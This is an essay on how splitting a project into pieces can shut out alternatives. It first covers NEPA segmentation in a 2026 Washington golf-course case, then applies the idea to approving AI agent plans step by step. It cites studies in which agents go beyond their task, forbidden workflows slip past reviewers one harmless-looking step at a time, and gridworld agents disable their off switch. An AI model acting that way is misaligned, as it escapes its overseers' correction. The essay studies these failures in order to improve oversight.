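In October 2026, a federal trial judge in Washington considered a clearer example of an agency dividing its own project. *D.C. Preservation League v. U.S. Department of the Interior* concerns the East Potomac Golf Course, a public site near the White House with three courses. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026) describes the events.

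National Park Service studies in 2017 and 2019 recommended restoring the site while keeping its three-course layout and historic trees. The National Links Trust, a nonprofit, took over the site in 2020 under a lease that included these recommendations, but little of the work was done. The studies had therefore already described a serious alternative to a complete redesign.

In October 2025, the government deposited more than 30,000 cubic yards of soil from the demolition of the White House East Wing on the course. According to Democracy Forward's *Challenging the Trump-Vance Administration’s Attempts to Convert a Longstanding Public Recreational Space*, written by the opponents' lawyers, the soil contained wires, pipes and bricks, and nobody appeared to have tested it for contamination. The government relied on a categorical exclusion to deposit the soil, and ended the nonprofit's lease two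 months later.

President Trump announced in January 2026 that he wanted a golf course fit for the U.S. Open. The D.C. Preservation League and two local golfers sued on 13 February under NEPA, the National Historic Preservation Act and the law governing the Park Service (Coombe, 2026, *League v. Department of Interior*). In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum presented a design for a single 18-hole course to replace the existing three courses.

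Judge Ana Reyes was at first unwilling to intervene. At a July hearing, she pressed the opponents to explain what power she had to stop the project and what harm they had shown (WTOP, *Judge won’t stop East Potomac Golf Links plans*, 2026). The government assured her that the redesign was only a concept and would get a full NEPA review, and its lawyers agreed to give notice before workers removed more than ten trees or started major construction.

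On 9 October, the Friday before a holiday weekend, the government approved a tree management plan under a second categorical exclusion and notified the court and the opponents at 4:55 p.m. The next day, workers cut down nearly 430 trees. In an order quoted in CBS News' *Judge continues to block Trump admin. from cutting down trees*, Reyes wrote that they would have removed hundreds more if rain had not delayed them. Lowenstein Sandler adds that the government removed 200 trees that the plan had not specifically identified, and tried to justify this only afterwards.

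Reyes ordered a temporary halt on 12 October. After a seven-hour hearing, she replaced it on 26 October with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. The injunction bars the government from removing or damaging trees without her permission. The government must also give ten business days' notice before closing any part of the park or changing it irreversibly.

The changes to the soil, the lease and the trees each made restoration less attractive. Ending the lease removed the organisation that was supposed to carry out the restoration, and nobody can restore a historic tree after cutting it down. But clearing the site helped anyone who wanted to build a new course. Even if the government had kept its promise to review the final design, it would have compared the options with hundreds of trees already gone.

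### Why the judge did not defer

The government argued that *Seven County* required the court to accept both the division of the work and the use of categorical exclusions. It treated segmentation claims as no longer available, but Reyes concluded that neither the Supreme Court nor the end of CEQ's regulations had barred them.

She read *Seven County* as requiring courts to defer only if an agency had drawn "a reasonable and manageable line" between the pieces. She thought this line was unreasonable because two agencies controlled all the work, which took place at one site over a short period.

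| | Utah railway | Pipeline to Mexico | Golf course |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency reviewed | The whole railway | The border stretch | Soil and trees, under separate exclusions |
| What opponents wanted included | Oil drilling and refining | The rest of the pipeline | The complete redesign |
| Who controlled the rest | Other companies and regulators | The company and Texas regulators | The same two federal agencies |
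| Result | Agency won | Agency won | Agency lost, for now |

Reyes also thought that *Seven County* deference probably does not apply when an agency uses a categorical exclusion. She reasoned that the Supreme Court wanted judges to respect detailed environmental analysis, whereas an exclusion indicates "the absence of review". On this view, courts would defer more to agencies that do more analysis, which would give agencies a good reason to compare whole plans before they start.

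This part of her ruling is open to challenge. Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* notes that Congress defined exclusions in the statute in 2023. An appeals court could treat the choice of an exclusion as an ordinary agency judgment and give it the usual deference. Reyes could still be right about segmentation, since she found that the government's division failed even under *Seven County*.

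The case also depended on whether a complete plan existed. The government said there was none, and called the tree cutting routine maintenance based on the 2019 study. Reyes found this "pretextual". Officials had not acted on most of the study's other recommendations for seven years, according to NPR's *A judge halted D.C. golf course renovations*, and the president had announced on the morning of the hearing that work would begin immediately. She could not say exactly when the plan became final, but had no doubt it was well before 15 October.

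Her uncertainty about the date leaves the government a possible argument about the soil, which arrived three months before Trump's January announcement. If officials were just looking for somewhere to put it at the time, it was part of a larger golf project only in hindsight. Reyes did connect the soil to the project, and the government's account had lost much of its credibility by then. But the evidence linking the tree cutting to the redesign is stronger, because the cutting came after the design was published.

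Officials had also accepted in July that major renovations would need environmental review, but in October their lawyers argued that the court could not review the renovations under the Administrative Procedure Act. Reyes refused to let them change position. She treated the plan as final enough to challenge because the soil, the ended lease, the lost trees and the announced closure already had practical consequences.

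Few opponents of a project have evidence this good. A highway department that widens a road two miles at a time will rarely publish a picture of the finished corridor and announce that work on all of it is starting. The golf ruling shows that a judge can still reject an obvious split after *Seven County*, but a department with vaguer plans will be harder to challenge.

### A preliminary ruling under appeal

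Reyes decided only that the opponents were likely to win. A trial court's preliminary ruling does not bind other judges, and she could change her mind after hearing the full case. The government has also accused her of bias and asked her to withdraw from the case, but she refused.

The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal to the D.C. Circuit on 27 October, according to Raw Story's *DOJ races to appeals court as Trump's golf course overhaul in jeopardy* (2026). It then asked Reyes to pause the injunction, arguing that tree removal was separate from the championship course. She refused on 10 November, according to *Trump Admin. Still Can't Cut Trees At DC Golf Course* (Berg, 2026).

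The government had planned to close the course on 15 November for 15 months. On 14 November, Reyes ordered it to keep the park and course open during their usual hours. The order lasts until 28 November unless she changes it sooner, and does not require the government to run the golf course, according to KIOS's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump from moving ahead on Washington public golf course* (2026). Repairs can continue, and officials can close off an area around an immediate hazard if they tell her within 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration can’t close D.C. Golf Course for now, judge rules*. Trump said he would appeal this order too, WGCU's *Trump blasts judge for halting his Washington golf project* (2026) reports.

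The appeal could produce the first appellate ruling on how *Seven County* applies when federal agencies divide a project they fully control. The court could also decide the case on a narrower ground, such as whether there was a final decision to challenge, and leave the segmentation question unresolved.

The injunction came too late to save the trees already cut, whatever happens on appeal. Reyes had relied for months on the government's assurances, which was a reasonable way to keep the court from having to supervise a golf course. But if a court waits for clear proof of a larger plan, it will often get that proof only when the first irreversible work begins.

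### What deference saves and what it hides

The best argument for deference is that opponents can always name one more thing to study. A review of the Utah railway could cover the refineries that process the oil, then the filling stations that sell the fuel, then the emissions from individual cars, since each step is foreseeable. If a court can send back a 3,600-page EIS because its scope was too narrow, the next agency will write a longer one to protect itself, which will delay the project without necessarily improving it.

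Agencies also know things that judges don't. A highway department can assess whether money for the next phase is likely, and whether two junctions need the same traffic model. A judge sees the case years later, through documents that lawyers have chosen. If two project boundaries are both sensible, there is little benefit in letting the judge replace the agency's choice with the other.

These are good reasons to trust an agency's traffic forecast, but deferring to its choice of scope is riskier. If the forecast in an EIS is wrong, opponents can hire an engineer and point out the mistake. But if the agency reviews only two miles of road and leaves out the railway, there is no forecast of railway passengers to criticise. A judge who asks whether the agency's explanation fits the evidence will find that it does, because the agency's choice of scope determined what evidence it collected.

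A company that applies for a permit usually describes the project first, and the agency may accept that description as the scope of its review. A judge who then defers to the agency in effect lets the company choose which alternatives the public sees.

Which argument is stronger depends partly on how well judges can recognise a bad split. As an invented example, suppose agencies divide 100 large projects, and for ten of them a review of the whole project would find a plan worth 50 more. Each whole-project review costs 8 in fees and delay. The example assumes that officials adopt the better plan whenever a review finds one.

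| What judges do | Whole-plan reviews | Better plans found | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every split | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject every split | 100 | 10 | −300 |
| Reject 25 splits at random | 25 | 2.5 on average | −75 |
| Reject 25 splits, including six of the ten bad ones | 25 | 6 | 100 |

Complete deference is better than reviewing everything or having a judge guess what to review, but a judge who can pick out suspicious splits does better still. Here, the extra reviews are worthwhile if at least 16 per cent of them find a better plan. If judges choose at random, only 10 per cent do.

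Reyes's reasons for rejecting the golf course split could help with that choice. A division deserves more suspicion when one agency controls all the pieces, the pieces are close together, and work on them happens at about the same time. That agency can also choose another plan, so a wider review is more likely to be useful. A wider review is less likely to change anything when the remaining pieces belong to other companies and other regulators, as in Utah.

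A judge who relied on these signs would still miss some bad splits, such as a corridor that a department widens over twenty years with long gaps between projects. To catch those, the judge would also have to make the department respond whenever opponents name a plausible alternative to the whole plan.

The figures also leave out how agencies respond. If agencies expect judges to reject obvious splits, some will review the whole plan without being sued, which makes scrutiny more valuable than the table shows. Others will study far too much for fear of losing, which makes it less valuable. The Supreme Court worried mainly about excessive study, but there isn't enough evidence to say which response is more common in disputes over scope.

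### A bill on the scope of review

Congress could narrow the courts' choices further. The House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to speed up permits, in December 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The House version would limit a NEPA review to effects that the "immediate project" directly causes, and would exclude effects that are speculative or that come from projects separate in time or place.

Much of this would write the *Seven County* holding into statute. It would also go further. The Supreme Court still lets an agency study another project's effects if it thinks they are useful, but under the House text an official might not be allowed to include the next phase of a road in the total.

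The bill would not settle when two pieces of work are part of the same project. In the golf case, the government could argue that the immediate project is the tree removal, and its opponents could argue that it is the whole redesign. But the word "immediate" would favor the side arguing for a narrower scope, and it would give a judge who already had to defer to the agency another reason to accept that scope.

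## Approving an AI-drafted plan step by step

People can split a project in much the same way when an AI system does the work and they approve its actions one at a time. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by editing files, running code or sending messages. In step approval, a person gives the agent a goal, the agent drafts a plan, and the software pauses before certain actions so that the person can say yes or no. Under plan approval, the person compares whole plans before the work starts and consents to one.

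Many products show people a plan as well. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the intended workflow and asking the person to confirm any irreversible, ambiguous or unusual action. But previewing a single plan is only part of plan approval, because the person has no alternative to compare it with.

### Drexler's separation of roles

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes an arrangement that would give people that comparison. It divides the work as follows:

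1. Generative models draft several different plans from a prompt, which can include a goal and a budget.
2. Independent systems criticise and compare the drafts, which helps people choose one.
3. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small, bounded actions.
4. Independent monitoring guides changes to the plan.

Drexler, an Oxford researcher, was mainly worried about a single powerful agent that plans in secret and acts on its own goals. But his arrangement also suits the problem of lost alternatives, because people choose between plans while all of them are still on paper, and most drafts are discarded. He thought the arrangement would best fit large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and saw no need for it in narrow ones like driving a car.

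Comparing drafts helps only if they differ in substance. If four drafts recommend the same supplier on different timetables, a hospital manager can choose only the timetable. The prompt can cause this, much as a narrow statement of purpose can exclude a railway from an environmental review. For example, a prompt to "replace our records system" rules out upgrading the old one. Critics can also miss the same options as the drafters, especially if both roles use the same model. Drexler argues for his approach but does not test it.

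### Four approvals at a hospital

Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent to replace an ageing patient records system. The agent drafts a plan to buy one supplier's package and use it for the next five years. Nobody drafts the three rival plans:

- **Network:** use the package for two years, then join a shared records network that neighbouring hospitals are about to build.
- **Separate systems:** buy different software for the wards, the pharmacy and the laboratory, and link it through an open data format that any supplier can use.
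- **Upgrade:** keep the present system and modernise it.

The agent then asks for four approvals, and the manager says yes each time.

| Approval | What the manager compares | Rival plans left after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a data format | The supplier's own format, ready now, or an open format that takes six weeks longer | All three, since nobody has moved any records |
| Migrate the records | This month or next month | Upgrade, while the old system still runs. Separate systems would need a second full migration, and the network now costs more than the package |
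| Sign a support contract | Five years at $1.6 million a year, or yearly renewal at $2 million | Upgrade, but the hospital would also owe money for a package it no longer used |
| Switch off the old system | Paying for the old licence or saving the money | None |

Storing the records in the supplier's format makes the network plan more expensive than the five-year contract, which costs $8 million. Under the network plan, the hospital would pay $4 million for two years of yearly support and $3 million for three years of network fees, plus the cost of moving its records a second time. That move would cost $0.5 million from the open format, for a total of $7.5 million, but $2 million from the supplier's format, for a total of $9 million.

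With the open format, the network plan costs $7.5 million, or $7.6 million if preparing that format adds $0.1 million at the start. Even at $7.6 million, it is $0.4 million cheaper than staying with the package. With the supplier's format, the network plan costs $9 million. So by the time the manager sees the support contract, even someone who knows about the network should sign for five years, just as an official with Route West half built should finish it.

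The format looked like the least important of the four decisions. Reversing it would have taken an afternoon before the migration, but much more work afterward. Switching off the old system is the only step that looks plainly irreversible, but by then the hospital has little left to decide. A product that asks for approval only before irreversible actions would probably ask the manager too late.

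*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an earlier check, in which an agent looks for consequential choices that nobody has settled before it executes a plan, and asks about them before starting any work that depends on them. At the hospital, the agent could ask the manager about the format before the migration. This would save the network plan only if someone also saw the connection between the format and the network.

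### How well people judge a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effects of letting people change an agent's plan, its actions, both or neither. The 248 participants, split into four groups, all worked on the same six simulated tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Three of its six draft plans had flaws.

The table gives each plan's quality on a five-point scale, with ranges covering the averages of different groups. The last column shows how many participants trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

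| Task | Draft plan | After participants could edit it | Participants who judged the plan correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

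Participants usually trusted the plans, whether they were sound or flawed. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans looked convincing because they were orderly and covered most of the request. Editing improved the currency exchange plan, which had combined two transactions in one step, but it made all three sound plans worse.

Participants who checked the agent's actions caught a different kind of error. The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but when the agent carried it out, it often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 3 to 6 per cent of trips were correct when the agent worked alone, compared with 22 to 23 per cent when participants could correct its actions. In their study, He and colleagues concluded that involving users in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning, though the gain was statistically clear only for the Japan trip.

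*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one action, which is a good reason to keep step approval. A hospital manager who chose the best of four plans would still want someone to check that the agent was moving the right patients' records.

The experiment is weaker evidence against plan approval. Each participant saw only one draft, and a flaw may be easier to notice beside a draft that lacks it. Only about half of the participants could edit the draft, and none could revise the plan once execution began. The tasks were also small, and a task such as setting an alarm has few alternative plans.

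*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a more flexible system, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code. The user can edit its draft plan, ask for a new one or accept it. Twelve people each spent an hour using it for errands such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited the plan to suit their preferences, and most kept changing it while the agent worked, with mixed success. One participant complained that the system seemed to have "a set idea" and did not adapt when given another option.

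Four of the twelve wanted a third choice when the system asked them to approve or deny an action. Four also wanted to go back, change a finished step and rerun the task from there. Both options would be useful in the hospital example. A manager who refuses the migration might mean "not this month" or "not this supplier", and a "deny" button doesn't show which.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115 more. They recommend that tools let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action, and show more clearly which actions people can reverse.

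### How people approve single actions

Many people stop approving every action once they are used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

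Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That interpretation is plausible for code, which people can test. Watching and stepping in would work less well for the hospital's data format, because nothing goes visibly wrong when the agent picks the supplier's own format.

When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches, at 35 per cent of stops, while requests for approval made up 11 per cent. The 35 per cent figure is the most encouraging one for plan approval, but it does not show whether the approaches were alternative plans for the whole task or options for a small detail, such as a file name. The data also cover only software work between late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the reasons.

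Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, but it judged each action separately because it could not reliably link them into sequences. A reviewer who assesses a road in two-mile segments has the same limitation. Copying one patient's record is easy to undo, so an agent that copies two million records performs two million reversible actions. By the time it finishes, switching to a rival plan may be too expensive.

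People were also less involved in complex tasks, where alternatives to the whole plan are probably most common. They were involved in 87 per cent of the simplest actions but only 67 per cent of actions in highly complex tasks. Anthropic thinks that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise reports that oversight of single actions is under strain, and mentions reviewing plans before execution as another form of oversight.

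### Comparisons of different kinds of review

Several newer studies compare approval methods. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them beyond its assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, for the person to decide. A third group wrote four standing rules before the assistant began.

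Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants, those who decided in advance through standing rules blocked fewer oversteps than either of the other groups. A person had explicitly approved most of the oversteps that went ahead. These results suggest that we should not expect too much from early decisions, but a rule such as "ask me before spending money" is not a plan, and the participants never compared one course of action with another.

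Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when people should review an agent's work. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete only about 35 per cent of ten-step tasks without an error. The researchers wrote a formula that places checks where they should save the most time, then had 48 people supervise agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them.

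The extra checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the agent made its mistake early, saved almost none when the mistake came in the middle, and added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Early checks would suit the hospital too, since the format choice came first. But Zhou and colleagues asked people to find errors, and the supplier's format worked, so it was not an error in that sense. Their formula also measures only time, on the assumption that the agent can redo whatever came after the mistake, so it does not account for a plan that has become too expensive.

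More information can help people decide whether to approve a single step. People can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how often reviewers approve such requests. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on actions that broke a restriction the user had set.

| What reviewers saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
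|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Its exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, first the action's exact details and then the restriction and the history. The gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Like an analysis of cumulative effects, the method helps a reviewer see what the steps add up to. This is valuable when the total breaks a rule, but the hospital's four steps broke no rule, and the manager could have read a complete and accurate log of them without learning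 that the network existed.

A clearer display may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the last of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident in their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

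These studies measured errors, forbidden actions, time, trust and plan quality, but none measured lost alternatives. An approval could score well on all of these measures and still rule out a better plan. A direct test would give people a task with a known better plan, have some approve steps and others compare plans, and record how often each group finished with the worse one. Until someone runs that test, the claim that step-by-step approval loses good plans rests on reasoning from examples like the hospital's and on the experience with roads.

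### Where the parallel is close

In both settings, the party proposing the action usually decides what the reviewer sees. A pipeline company describes its project in a permit application, and an AI agent breaks a task into steps and words the requests for approval. The software's developers also help decide what the user reviews. In *Magentic-UI*, they label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user about actions that are always irreversible, carries out those that never are without asking, and has a model judge the rest.

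Those labels describe kinds of action, such as uploading a file or scrolling down a page, but don't reflect where an action falls in a plan. At the hospital, choosing the data format might be one line in a settings file, so the agent could do it without asking for approval. Categorical exclusions carry a similar risk, because an agency that excludes a class of small actions may overlook what one of them leads to.

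An honest agent with a well-meaning designer could still produce the sequence in the table. By starting with the easiest step, an agent can unintentionally commit a hospital to the rest of a plan, much as a short budget can commit a highway department. Checking only for deception is therefore not enough to judge whether step approval is safe.

### Where the parallel is weaker

People can undo many software steps, whereas a road stays in place for decades. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds, and a hospital can keep a copy of its old records. If everything is easy to undo, the order of approvals hardly matters, because the better plan is still available at the end. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends that systems prefer drafts, dry runs and staged execution for this reason. The hospital could try both formats on a thousand records before moving the rest.

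A step becomes harder to undo as people build on it. Restoring an old file is harder when forty other files rely on the new one. Contracts, payments and sent messages also involve people who have no obligation to help reverse them. If the agent takes an irreversible step before asking, the person gets what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control".

Redrafting is also quick. The first tier of review for Interstate 11 took years, whereas an AI system can draft four plans for a hospital in minutes. This greatly weakens the best argument for reviewing a road in pieces, which is that reviewing the whole takes too much time and money. Somebody still has to check the drafts by phoning the neighbouring hospitals to find out whether the network will open on time and what it will charge. The results from He and colleagues suggest that a manager who skips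 this will believe whichever draft reads well.

Another difference is that outside parties usually cannot sue. Opponents of a road can ask a judge to reject how an agency has drawn the project's boundaries, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the agency a reason to explain them. Nurses and patients generally cannot challenge in court how a manager divides a software project into approvals, although other laws may protect their data. The people most likely to know about the network may never hear that anyone is choosing a format. On the other hand, the manager can stop the agent and ask for another plan without a court's permission, and a hospital that approves a bad plan also bears the consequences.

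The parallel is weakest when the agent replans as it goes. Many agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one. *Magentic-UI* drafts a plan first, but in one set of automated browsing tests it had a 53 per cent chance of replanning during a task. In *Kleppe*, the Supreme Court would not require a regional study without a regional proposal, and a manager can similarly have no whole plan to review. Even if the agent writes one on request, it may be out of date within days.

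Some choices have to be made no matter how often the agent reorders the work. The hospital must choose a data format before it moves any records and a supplier before it signs a contract. The manager can ask for alternatives for both at the start and leave the rest of the plan open.

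## Applying the segmentation tests to AI plans

Managers who asked for alternatives to every step of an agent's work would get very little done, so they need a way to tell which steps warrant alternatives. Judges and highway officials had the same problem with roads, and each of their tests can become a question for the person approving an agent's plan. The tests' relevance to AI plans is an inference, since courts and agencies wrote them for public works and the cases described earlier did not involve AI agents.

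| Legal test | Question for the approver | What it would catch at the hospital | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent utility | Would I want this step if no other followed? | A support contract for a package that holds no records yet | A migration that is useful by itself but rules out the shared network |
| Logical termini | Does it end in a usable state? | A migration that stops with half the records in each system | A poor plan whose every stage leaves the hospital running |
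| Foreclosure | Which rival plans does it close or make dearer? | Moving the records into the supplier's format | A rival that nobody has named |
| Connected actions | Which earlier approvals belong with it? | A format, a migration and a contract that amount to one purchase | The lost network, if the records have already moved |
| Programmatic or tiered review | Has anyone compared the whole plan with others, and what would reopen that choice? | The lack of any rival drafts | A comparison that used the wrong prices |

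### Using the questions

An agent's single actions are much smaller than a segment of road, and nearly all of them would fail the independent utility test. Opening a file, for example, is not useful on its own. The test works better for deciding how much to include in one approval. The manager can keep adding actions until the group would be worth having even if the agent stopped there. Choosing a data format is useless until somebody moves records into it, so the format and the migration belong in one request. The manager could still approve that request without hearing about the network.

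A usable end state matters more for an agent than for a road crew in one respect, because an agent can stop at any moment if it hits an error or runs out of budget. The review may also need to cover more than the work itself, as it did for roads where traffic continued past the construction. If the agent changes a data format, a reviewer should check the pharmacy's software, the billing system and anything else that reads the data.

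An answer to the foreclosure question needs rough figures as well as a list, so the manager can tell whether the added cost could change which plan is best, as it did with the supplier's format.

Reviewing earlier approvals helps when several steps add up to something forbidden, but a manager who wants to keep the network available has to look ahead to later steps. In the Idaho logging case, the court refused to let the Forest Service justify a road by timber sales that the agency called too uncertain to study. An approver can likewise require an agent that justifies one step by a later one to include both in the same request.

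The manager should also write down which facts decided the choice of plan. Suppose the hospital chooses the network, expecting to pay fees of $1 million a year for three years. The network's $0.4 million advantage over the package disappears if the annual fee is more than about $133,000 higher than expected, so the hospital should compare the plans again if it receives a quote above about $1.13 million a year or finds a cheaper alternative.

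### Measuring lost options

Software could help answer the foreclosure question if it could estimate how a step affects other plans. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the labels now used in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. A provider can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (repeating the call changes nothing further) or open-world. Under the specification, these labels are advisory hints, and none indicates how using a tool would affect other plans.

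Researchers had tried a more general approach before language-model agents became common. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without a list of everything it might damage. In one of their examples, a vase stands in the agent's shortest path. In another, the agent has to make an omelette. It can walk round the vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on every irreversible act would be too strict. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward instead:

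total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, β is the weight of the penalty, and d is the distance between the current state of the world, s, and a baseline state, s′. Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there, and in the discounted version it falls as the path from s to x gets longer. The "max" counts only losses, so new options cannot cancel lost ones.

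Suppose a world has ten states and distance does not matter. If the baseline leaves eight states within reach and the agent's action leaves only five of those eight, d is 3/10. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, would give any irreversible act the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues rejected it because an agent would then receive the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

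Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer gives the agent a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones, R₁ to Rₙ, which represent other things that somebody might want. The formulas are

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

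The symbol a is an action, and ∅ is doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Scale turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could otherwise attain, and λ sets how heavily that share counts.

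Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 6 and 4 if it does nothing and 3 and 5 if it acts. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4. Divided by the scale of 10 and multiplied by a λ of 0.67, it lowers the agent's reward by about 0.27. The formula penalizes the change in the second goal even though that goal became easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize increases because an agent that prevents people from switching it off also becomes better able to pursue its goals, and they wanted the penalty to cover that.

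They tested AUP in gridworlds, simulated boards of a few squares, where the agent had to avoid acts such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent behave carefully. A version that learned by trial and error still disabled its off switch, because the penalty compared acting with not acting for only one step, and the shutdown came later. These results support the idea that protecting arbitrary goals also protects useful ones, but gridworlds are far simpler than a hospital, where nobody could calculate Q for every plan.

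### One large loss in four small steps

Suppose a rule allows any step that reduces the attainable value of a rival plan by up to 1, and that value starts at 10. The agent may not cut it to 6 in one step, but it can do so in four steps of 1 each. If the same limit applied to the total reduction, it would block the second step.

A measure's baseline determines whether the measure shows the full loss. The table applies three baselines from the side-effects research to these four steps, assuming nothing else changes.

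| Baseline | The world for comparison | Measured loss at each step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As the agent first found it | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The agent may block changes by other people |
| Inaction | As it would be if the agent had never acted | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The agent may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest step | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Delayed effects can escape |

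Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the drawbacks with conveyor belts. An agent with a starting-state baseline takes a dish of sushi off the belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible. With an inaction baseline, an agent that has earned a reward for rescuing a vase may put it back on the belt to break, since it would have broken if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, but if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only later, so the harm has to be predicted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared what would happen over time if the agent did nothing further.

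An agent using the stepwise baseline is like the reviewer of Route West's third segment, who compares only what is still to come. But an agent can add up its stepwise penalties even if a reviewer does not. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 post that introduced AUP, Turner argued that breaking a plan into smaller increments would not make the penalty too lenient, because by the triangle inequality the lengths of several short moves add up to at least the length of the direct move.

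The 2019 formula gives a similar answer in the example above. With λ at 1 and no discounting, the penalty for cutting the rival from 10 to 6 in one step is 4/10, or 0.40. In four steps, the penalties add up to 1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7, or about 0.48. Splitting therefore doesn't benefit an agent that counts the whole sum, though a large enough reward would still outweigh either penalty. The loophole arises under rules that apply a separate limit to each step, which is how most approval buttons work.

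Turner found that an agent can also miss the total if it uses penalties only to grade future plans, because it then ignores those it has already incurred. It might never plan to press a penalized button more than five times, yet keep pressing it indefinitely if each attempt failed and it made a new plan. His fix was to count past penalties against any new plan that involves acting, until the end of a long fixed period. A manager could do something similar by keeping a short ledger of each rival plan's cost at the start and its cost now. The entry for the network would rise from $7.5 million to $9 million when the records moved.

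Turner also considered penalising the difference made by the whole plan, so that the number of steps would not matter. He decided against this because the agent might judge the plan differently halfway through than it had at the start. However, his step-by-step version can penalise a plan that has little effect overall but needs a drastic early stage, such as taking the hospital's records offline for a night to copy them. He left that problem open. Penalising the drastic stage does make some sense, because the hospital would be left without its records if the agent failed that night.

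### Whose options count

These formulas measure the agent's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and a related method. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner used the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's because measuring what people can attain is complicated. This substitution could fail at the hospital if the agent can convert any record in seconds. Moving everything into the supplier's format would then take it almost no effort, while the hospital may still face a $2 million bill to convert and check the records.

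Empowerment, a related measure of how much control an agent has over future states, has the same limitation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it to evaluate agents from records of their behaviour, without specifying a goal. This could reveal growing capabilities, but an agent's control over its surroundings is a poor guide to which plans are still practical for its user.

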